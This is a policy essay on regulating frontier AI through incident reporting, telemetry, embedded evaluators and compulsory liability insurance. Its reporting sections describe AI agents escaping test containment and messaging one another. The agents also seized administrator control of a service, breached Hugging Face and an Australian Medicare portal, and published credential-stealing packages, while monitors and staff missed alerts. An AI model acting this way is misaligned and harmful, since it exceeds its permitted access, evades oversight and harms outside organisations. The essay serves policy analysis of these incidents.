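Reporting deadlines achieve little if the law doesn't cover the incident. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The breach had not caused the kind of harm that three of the state's four categories of reportable incident require. The fourth, deception by a model, depends on judging that catastrophic risk is materially higher. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that no developer can make that judgment with confidence. New York and Illinois use the same four categories,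 so their laws have the same gap.

The compute threshold creates another difficulty, since LawAI notes that public information doesn't establish whether OpenAI's research model exceeded it.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, although it was uncertain whether it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind courts. The act also may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, was also involved in the breach, and LawAI thinks its involvement is the more natural ground for the report.

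OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' credentials.

Even a mandatory incident report can contain very little. California's SB 53 requires only a brief description of the incident, when it occurred, why it counts as critical and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The law gives the Office of Emergency Services no specific power to demand a technical investigation afterwards.

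Governor Newsom has ordered officials to recommend a wider definition that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI suggests that developers report certain observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. This is a better rule because a company can apply it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now supports strengthening the statute.

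### What happened in 2026, and when

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | July 11–13 | June 19 | From April |
| Developer identified it | July 20 | By August 12 | By July 30 |
| Notice | Hugging Face on July 20, public on July 21 | Government agency on September 10 | Public on July 30 |
| Breach to identification | 9 days from the start | Up to 54 days | Up to about four months |
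| Identification to notice | Less than a day | At least 29 days | Depends on when Anthropic found each breach |

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and gaining internet access they should not have had. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff investigated, traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents' activity had disabled an internal service, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on July 7.

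The agents reached the internet again on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it, but did not know that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to discover that its agents were behind the attack, and they told Hugging Face on July 20.

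The Medicare breach took much longer to come out. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not email Services Australia until September 10. The email came 83 days after the breach, using Australian dates for both. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day because it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.

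Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, so the announcement came 91 to 120 days after the earliest breach. The models had reached the internet from test environments that Anthropic believed were sealed, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face breach nine days before Anthropic's announcement, and that breach may have prompted Anthropic to search its old records.

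All these breaches occurred during internal training or testing. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues had recommended incident reporting to monitor models after release. A system limited to released models would have missed much of what happened.

### Which delays telemetry could have shortened

Telemetry could have helped most between July 8, when the agents first reached the internet after the rebuild, and the alert on July 19. A reliable alarm on the first connection would have given OpenAI three days to stop the tests before the agents compromised Hugging Face. OpenAI already had an automatic review system, which it uses to monitor agents in its commercial products, but the system was not running in the research environment. When staff later applied it to records from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

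More data would not have prevented the mistakes of June 27 and July 5. OpenAI had the alerts and investigated them, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Sending the same alerts to a regulator would have helped only if someone there had understood them better and acted within days. A standing rule might have worked better, such as a licence condition requiring a developer to pause a test whenever an agent gets past its containment, until someone outside the team running the test approves a restart.

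In the Medicare case, better monitoring could have eliminated most of the 54 days it took OpenAI to identify the breach. The company discovered it only because the Hugging Face incident had led it to review old runs. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have found out without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

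OpenAI chose to wait the 29 days between identification and notice. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people affected, and that it had since learned to give notice even with partial information. A legal deadline would have been more useful in this case than telemetry. A five-day limit running from August 12 would have expired on August 17, 24 days before the email, and California's 15-day limit would have expired two weeks before it. But neither deadline would have started to run until OpenAI knew about the breach, so a company that monitors its models poorly can meet every deadline and still report months after a breach. LawAI therefore recommends a duty to maintain reasonable methods of detecting incidents.

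OpenAI also chose not to disclose that its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and that employees had known for weeks. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode fits neither of the EU code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm.

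OpenAI published its own disclosure rules on September 16. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, so the voluntary deadlines apply to the less serious incidents. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach would have counted as complex. OpenAI has good reason to delay publishing details of an unrepaired weakness, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim or a regulator in confidence. It has since promised to notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

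### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator could also rely on human evaluators. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's level of access, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match this. Such evaluators can ask why staff dismissed an alert and recognise problems that nobody defined in advance.

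Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, looks more independent. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot block what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture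 (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. No other evaluator has these terms yet. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs its permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators' access depends on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns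 from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which weakens one of the main advantages an evaluator has over telemetry.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. Before it signed these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reproduces a CNBC report.

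A company can limit an evaluation by setting its scope. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis of the Hugging Face incident in August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period included the attack but excluded the alerts of June 27 and July 5, when OpenAI could most easily have prevented it.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the state, and banks cannot revoke their access. Bank examiners also work in larger teams. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal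 documents. ARI's proposal would use government examiners from the start and bring in private evaluators only once enough qualified ones exist.

### Privacy, false alarms and overload

Data on behaviour can be much more intrusive than data on computation, because people tell chatbots about their health, their work and their families. OpenAI already uses models to search past conversations for signs that ChatGPT misbehaved, where users' settings allow it. One sign is a decline in the user's mood, and OpenAI found problems roughly twice as often in conversations with such a decline. But if 1% of other conversations contained a problem, about 98 out of 100 conversations flagged for a decline in mood would contain none. A regulator shouldn't receive private conversations on the basis of such weak evidence.

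Telemetry could begin with training and tests, where the breaches of 2026 occurred. Monitoring these thoroughly would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents with little intrusion on users' privacy, because training and tests need not involve customers' conversations. For public products, a developer could send officials counts of safeguard failures but keep the conversations, which officials could see only with a specific legal reason.

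False alarms are a problem even without private data. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. Suppose a monitor checks one billion runs a year and wrongly flags one in 10,000. Reviewing the 100,000 false alarms at 15 minutes each would take about 14 full-time staff. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one in a million, there would be about three false alarms a day, but a monitor that flags so few runs would probably miss more real incidents. A regulator could receive only the alerts that involve an outside system or a failure of containment, and leave the rest to the company and its evaluators.

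Developers would still decide what to record, so the rules would need to specify which events they must log and how long they must keep the logs. LawAI recommends preserving evidence of an incident for five years. The regulator could test the system by staging a harmless mock breach and checking whether an alert arrives. It should also be suspicious if a developer runs millions of tests and never reports a failed safeguard, since the developer may have stopped looking for failures.

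No regulator could read everything. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, using around 7,000 chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. That would come to more than $180 million over a year. By the hearing on October 6, the company had notified more than 100 organisations.

Officials can be slow to act on even a single email, as happened in Australia. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia provides for tips from the public and checks once a day. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the agency took the portal offline on September 15, five days after the email arrived. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until September 19. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would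 welcome. The reports would need to go to an office that is staffed around the clock and has the authority to act on them.

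## Why a licence might require insurance

With better reporting, officials would learn of a breach sooner, but the damage would still have to be paid for. A licence could also include a financial responsibility requirement, under which each developer must prove that it can pay for harm up to a stated sum. A company can meet this requirement with an insurance policy, a bond (another firm's promise to pay) or its own reserves. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) points out that drivers, contractors and nuclear operators in the United States already face such requirements.

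Insurance requirements exist because a company may be judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Even a company with billions of dollars is judgment-proof against a large enough loss. Insurance makes another firm's money available to pay the damages. It also creates moral hazard, because a company has less reason to avoid a loss that someone else will bear.

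The effect of requiring insurance depends a lot on who owns the insurer. A mutual insurer belongs to the companies it insures, which share its surpluses and losses. A captive insurer belongs to a single company and covers only that company's risks, so buying a policy from it is much like putting money aside.

### The economic argument

The argument for compulsory cover has four premises:

1. A frontier developer could cause a loss larger than it could pay.
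2. Because it would never pay the rest, it takes too little care.
3. An insurer with its own money at risk would monitor the developer's care and charge less for more of it.
4. The harm this prevented would exceed the harm from moral hazard.

If the premises are right, the insurance has to be compulsory, because a company gains nothing by insuring itself against damages it would never pay.

The argument also depends on liability law, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. Under the usual American rule, negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes strict liability instead, which courts apply to blasting with dynamite. The developer would then owe damages even if it had been careful. Victims could claim more easily, and insurers would have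 fewer legal arguments for refusing to pay.

### A trillion-dollar loss

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

The developer can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. Other people bear the remaining $900 million.

If the developer's licence requires $50 billion of cover, an accurate premium would be 0.1% of that, or $50 million a year, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. This raises the developer's expected cost to $150 million. A policy for $50 million, the most that the reinsurer Munich Re offers for errors by AI models, would add only $50,000.

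| Cover | Accurate yearly premium | Developer's expected yearly cost | Developer's saving if it halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $100 million | $50 million |
| $50 million | $50,000 | $100.05 million | $50.025 million |
| $2 billion | $2 million | $102 million | $51 million |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $150 million | $75 million |
| *Whole of society, for comparison* | | *$1 billion* | *$500 million* |

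The last column shows how much the developer would be willing to spend on safety. An uninsured developer would reject a programme that halved the risk for $60 million a year, but one with $50 billion of cover would adopt it. Neither would adopt a programme that cost $200 million, although society would gain $500 million.

These savings depend on the premium falling as soon as the risk does. If the insurer charges $50 million whatever the developer does, halving the risk saves the developer only $50 million, as it did without insurance. The developer may also become less careful about smaller losses. It could pay for a $40 billion loss itself, so without insurance it has good reason to prevent one. It loses that reason if the policy pays from the first dollar and the premium never changes. Weil would reduce this moral hazard by having the insurer pay only after the developer's own assets had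 run out.

### Why developers might take too little care

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the most detailed study of this argument, begins with an ideal world in which companies are rational and well informed and pay for all the harm they cause. These companies would spend on safety until the last dollar prevented only a dollar of harm. Trout then adds real-world conditions that make companies less careful, such as being judgment-proof (unable to pay all the damages they might owe). Insurance adds moral hazard, but insurers also work to reduce losses, for example by inspecting their customers or refusing to cover careless ones. If that work prevents more harm than the moral hazard causes, insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

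Insurance can therefore improve safety only where something already makes companies careless. Trout expects little improvement where a product harms the company's own customers, because they can take their business elsewhere. He thinks insurance could do much more about rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also escaped from a test.

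He doubts that being judgment-proof is the main problem at the largest developers. He takes $20 billion as the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay that much themselves, but many start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed more money from investors. He was using figures from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. It is now preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. A catastrophe would reduce that value, but paying $20 billion is much less likely to bankrupt Anthropic now than in 2025.

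This conclusion contradicts Trout's earlier work and Weil's. Weil still argues that the largest possible harms greatly exceed what AI companies would be worth in liquidation. Trout and Weil could both be right, because they are discussing losses of different sizes. The largest developers could pay for a $20 billion loss, but the company in the example could pay only a tenth of a $1 trillion loss.

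A $20 billion policy would cover only 2% of a $1 trillion loss, so insurance helps least with the largest losses. It makes the most difference to small companies, because a start-up with $1 billion in assets and $20 billion of cover could pay 21 times as much in claims as it could from its assets alone.

Trout thinks other pressures matter more at the large developers. A company competing for customers gains little advantage by preventing a rare disaster, whereas customers soon notice if its chatbot makes fewer mistakes. Safety research costs a lot at the start, and rivals can copy the results. An accident at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, but that company would bear only part of the damage. The company that most underestimates the danger may also build the most powerful systems fastest.

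An insurer isn't competing to develop AI, so it could concentrate on the disasters that developers neglect. Trout's evidence of this neglect includes news reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This supports the claim that developers take too little care, but it doesn't show that an insurer would know what to do about it.

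### Two versions of a mandate

Trout compares a poorly designed insurance requirement with a better one.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and companies that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small, frequent accidents | Specified catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
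| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for failures of critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
| Who may insure | Anyone, including a captive | No pure captives, and only insurers with a high financial rating |
| Result Trout expects | Little improvement in safety | One specialised insurer that studies the risk in advance |

Under the broad version, several insurers would compete for a new market. They could offer small policies and adjust their prices after seeing what claims came in. The largest developers would use captive insurers, which share the developers' owners and interests and so would do little to restrain them.

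An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each policy could not wait for its first loss to learn about the risk. It would have to study how a catastrophe might happen and what would prevent it. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6–10% of the sum insured. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to set up a mutual insurer, and threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they do not. Such an association is a pool through which a government can make insurers jointly cover a risk that none of them wants.

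In the trillion-dollar example, $2 billion of cover adds only 2% to the developer's expected cost. Trout's preferred mandate therefore can't do much about the judgment-proof problem at a large developer. It would have to work mainly through the insurer's inspections, conditions and research.

The price of the cover also matters. At 10% of the sum insured, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year, a hundred times the accurate premium in the example. Weil defends charging more for uncertain risks because a developer can lower the premium by making its models easier to evaluate. That works if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If it can't, it will charge both the same, and neither can lower its premium by being careful. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* argues that neither buyers nor sellers of insurance yet know how to price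 these risks.

Weil thinks insurers could initially assess risk from things they can observe before any loss, such as a model's training compute, its test results and how widely people use it. A policy would last a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, released a model's weights or found unexpected capabilities. The insurer could learn of some of these changes through telemetry if the licence or the policy gave it access.

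### Insurers or paid verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Weil proposes using insurers instead. He compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had a reason to be lenient because companies selling securities could shop around for a favourable rating. A verifier that approves a dangerous developer might lose its reputation or licence, but an insurer that makes the same mistake has to pay the resulting claims.

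Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy the products are usually the ones at risk, but he doubts it would work for AI, where much of the risk falls on third parties.

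He wants Congress to amend the FRONTIER Act to link verification to insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which requires less knowledge of AI than judging models does. An insurer could still hire specialist evaluators, but they would answer to a company that would lose money if they were wrong.

Weil relies on competition between insurers to produce accurate prices, whereas Trout prefers a single insurer. Trout has the better case for rare losses. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, it has a 98% chance of not happening in 20 years. An insurer could charge far too little all that time, win customers from more cautious competitors and never discover its mistake. Competing insurers also have less reason to pay for safety research, because once the research makes a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer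 a lower price. Competition should work better for smaller losses that happen often enough to expose bad pricing.

A single insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping the industry's normal practice undemanding, because courts in negligence cases often judge a company against that practice. Trout concedes this weakness, which is one reason he thinks insurance works best with strict liability.

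### A mutual owned by developers

Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani proposed a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 22, 2026). The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool their safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and lack the expertise to do this work. Most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

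All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that Kvist co-founded, and compulsory cover could bring it more business. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) states in a note that Trout finished the underlying research before joining the company and that the company did not fund it, but the September proposal came after he joined.

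*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites as a precedent the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city was full of closely packed wooden houses. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick, spread good fire-prevention practice and helped improve firefighting equipment. But it could learn which precautions worked because Philadelphia had many houses and frequent fires, whereas a frontier AI mutual would have a handful of members and, ideally, no catastrophes to learn from.

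Members of a mutual have a direct reason to watch each other, because they all pay when one of them causes a loss. They also understand the technology. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as companies do in the nuclear industry. He finds that most of the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

The law could strengthen this incentive by making every developer help pay for any catastrophe that one of them could not pay for alone. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "shared residual liability" and suggests that companies might respond by setting up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite being competitors.

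Suppose five developers like the one in the example, each with $100 billion in assets, must all contribute everything they own if any one of them causes the $1 trillion loss. The money available to victims rises from $100 billion to $500 billion. A developer that halves its own risk still saves only $50 million a year, because it could already lose all its assets, but its four competitors now also save $50 million each, for a total of $250 million. The $200 million-a-year safety programme is now worth adopting, if the others can make the risky developer pay for it or share the cost. A mutual could do that through its premiums and conditions.

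No legislature is likely to impose liability that severe, since it could bankrupt a careful company because of a careless competitor. A cap on each company's share would make the scheme less harsh but reduce the incentive. The nuclear industry has a capped version, in which reactor operators owe a retrospective premium after a large accident.

If five developers each paid $100 million a year into a mutual, it would need four years to accumulate $2 billion, even with no claims or expenses. Until then it would depend on outside insurers or on its members' promises to pay more after a loss. Competitors setting standards together could also exclude new companies or slow the whole industry's spending on safety. A regulator would need to approve the membership rules and see the mutual's inspection reports.

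### Where insurance has reduced harm

Pollution is probably the closest comparison to frontier AI in the evidence that Trout collects, because one company can harm many outsiders and go bankrupt before paying for it. Studies of environmental damage have found strong signs that companies take more risks when they would be unable to pay the damages they owed. The economist Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling found that compulsory insurance can improve environmental outcomes. Other studies suggest that insurance reduced the harm from large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks.

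Insurance worked less well for small, frequent pollution, where it had at best a weak benefit and sometimes seems to have made companies more careless. This fits Trout's case for requiring insurance only for catastrophes. However, a storage tank is easier to insure than an AI model, because an inspector can check its condition and there are records of past leaks from many similar tanks.

Evidence from car insurance suggests that monitoring can reduce risk. In an American study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, drivers could let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Those who accepted tended to be safer drivers already, and they became 30% safer when monitored. The effect might be smaller for AI developers monitored under a mandate, since they would not be volunteers. Monitoring also lets an insurer detect bad driving habits long before a crash. An AI insurer could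 similarly charge more to a developer whose agents kept getting out of their test environments.

Insurance has also failed to make customers more careful. Another study of car insurance found strong evidence of moral hazard. Insurers that cover company directors against lawsuits often do little to prevent corporate wrongdoing. Those that cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly coached them on how to avoid being sued, and less on how to treat staff fairly.

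Long delays between cause and claim make matters worse. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, too late for higher premiums to change what employers had done. Insurers also failed to anticipate the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 and the business losses from COVID-19 lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers can price a known danger even when its probability is uncertain, but not one that nobody has thought of. He suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new threats.

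Trout describes the customers he has in mind, founders of AI start-ups, as unusually optimistic and overconfident. The evidence is thinnest for such customers, and he found few studies that could show whether insurance itself makes overconfident people more careful.

### Lessons from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, resembles AI insurance because the technology changes quickly and one flaw can affect many customers at once. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, ordinary business policies at first covered some cyber losses without mentioning them. Insurers then added exclusions, and a separate cyber market developed. AI insurance has begun to develop in the same way, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that insurers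 are withdrawing cover when they could be setting standards.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff used this history in 2025 to argue that insurance has limited value for AI safety. Their most damaging objection, as Trout reports it, is that a cyber insurer can save money by helping a customer avoid liability without making the customer any safer. After a breach, insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information private. The victims then have less evidence for a claim, and other companies can't learn from the mistake. An AI insurer could have the same reason to hide the cause of an accident.

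Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to fill AI policies with exclusions, as they have in cyber insurance. Most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, although customers want more cover. Because attackers keep changing their tactics, past claims are a poor guide to which precautions will work next year.

Trout's better mandate addresses the objection about exclusions by forbidding the most important exclusions, although insurers could respond by refusing to sell the policy. Strict liability would partly address the objection about lawyers, because hiding evidence of carelessness helps less when the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. A developer could still hide evidence that its model caused the harm, so the licence should require developers to preserve logs and give them to the regulator after an incident, even if the insurer's lawyers advise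 against it.

Changing tactics are harder to deal with. A few large insurers do write big cyber policies and invest in modelling the risk, and Trout thinks their prices are about right overall. This suggests insurers can survive in a fast-changing market. It is weaker evidence that their customers become safer, because insurers can also stay profitable by raising premiums and limiting coverage.

### Harm that money cannot repair

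The opinion piece in Common Dreams makes the more basic objection that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody could pay for human extinction. The author concludes that only licensing, independent testing and a legal power to stop dangerous work can deal with such a risk. The author objects to relying on insurance alone, but still wants the licence to require insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms".

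Weil largely agrees. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, by Trout's figures. An insurer that could not pay for a loss that large has no more reason than a paid auditor to take the risk seriously. Weil would therefore require insurance only for losses that private insurers could pay. Insurers would have to disclose their assessments of more extreme risks and be liable for false ones, and the government would supervise those risks directly.

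He argues that compulsory cover would still reduce the chance of an extreme catastrophe, because many of the precautions that prevent ordinary claims also prevent disasters. These include protecting a model's weights, containing it during tests and monitoring its actions. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument, since weak safeguards and failed containment could also lead to something much worse. The overlap is probably smaller for biological weapons, because a developer can have excellent containment and still sell access to a model that gives dangerous advice.

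Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses, so that a developer pays for a catastrophe it almost caused. Suppose the developer in the example has a 10% chance each year of a near miss, and one near miss in 100 turns into the $1 trillion loss. That gives the same 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe. A court could set the damages for each near miss at

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

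The developer's expected payment is then 10% of $10 billion, or $1 billion a year, which equals the whole expected harm. A company with $100 billion in assets can pay $10 billion, so the judgment-proof problem largely disappears without any insurance.

A court would have to estimate the 1%, however, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of an event that has never happened. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the right award would be $1 billion. A developer facing a $10 billion bill would also have a strong reason to conceal its near misses. Courts could use this method only if somebody outside the company held records that the company could not alter.

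Weil suggests a government backstop for losses beyond what developers and insurers can pay. It would be modelled on the one for terrorism insurance, which limits total payouts to $100 billion a year. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Both could increase the compensation available to survivors. But a backstop could also weaken developers' incentive to take care, unless the government charged each one according to its risk. To set those charges, officials would have to make the safety judgments that Weil wanted to leave to insurers.

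## Whether insurers can cover frontier AI

A licence can require insurance only if somebody sells it. In late 2026 a frontier developer can buy ordinary business insurance and a small amount of cover written for AI, but far less than the $2 billion minimum that Trout proposes. The biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, according to George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo. But that cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", he said in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

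### What developers can buy

Large developers hold the usual corporate policies, such as cyber insurance and general liability, which pays for injuries to other people and damage to their property. Most neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is silent. The insurer has charged nothing for that risk, and the customer may not find out whether it is covered until making a claim. According to CSIS, a Delaware judge ruled in February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

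OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays up to $50 million if the model misses it. Armilla covers errors such as invented facts, up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in coverage, but only to customers that meet its own safety standard and pass outside tests every quarter.

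These policies suit a company that uses a model for a known task. A frontier developer sells a model that millions of people use for tasks the developer can't list in advance. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model.

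### How far the exclusions have spread

Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to a review of state records described in a Bloomberg Law article that the law firm Hunton republished. CSIS says more than 60 insurance groups have filed exclusions, and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests.

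The total of 2,369 filings makes the retreat look larger than it is so far. An insurer that operates nationally has to file in each state, so 60 groups could reach that total with about 40 filings each. A filing also gives the insurer only the option to use an exclusion. AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically and has no current plans to apply this one. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited and says customers should worry more about older exclusions that an insurer could apply to an AI claim, such as those for cyber losses or professional services.

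Even so, a broad exclusion would hurt frontier developers most. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A hospital with that clause would still be covered if a patient slipped on a wet floor, but an AI developer would have very little cover left, because nearly every claim against it involves AI. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents, the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face. CSIS adds that cyber policies often depend on who counts as a "user", and that an agent acting on its own may not count as one.

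Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". It will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on an exclusion. That could slow the spread of exclusions for ordinary businesses, which have many insurers to choose from.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that covering a catastrophic AI incident might be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". It called the AI insurance market "nascent and evolving", according to National Law Review, and said it might be unable to get cover for some liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Sellers adds that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay other parties' losses without limit.

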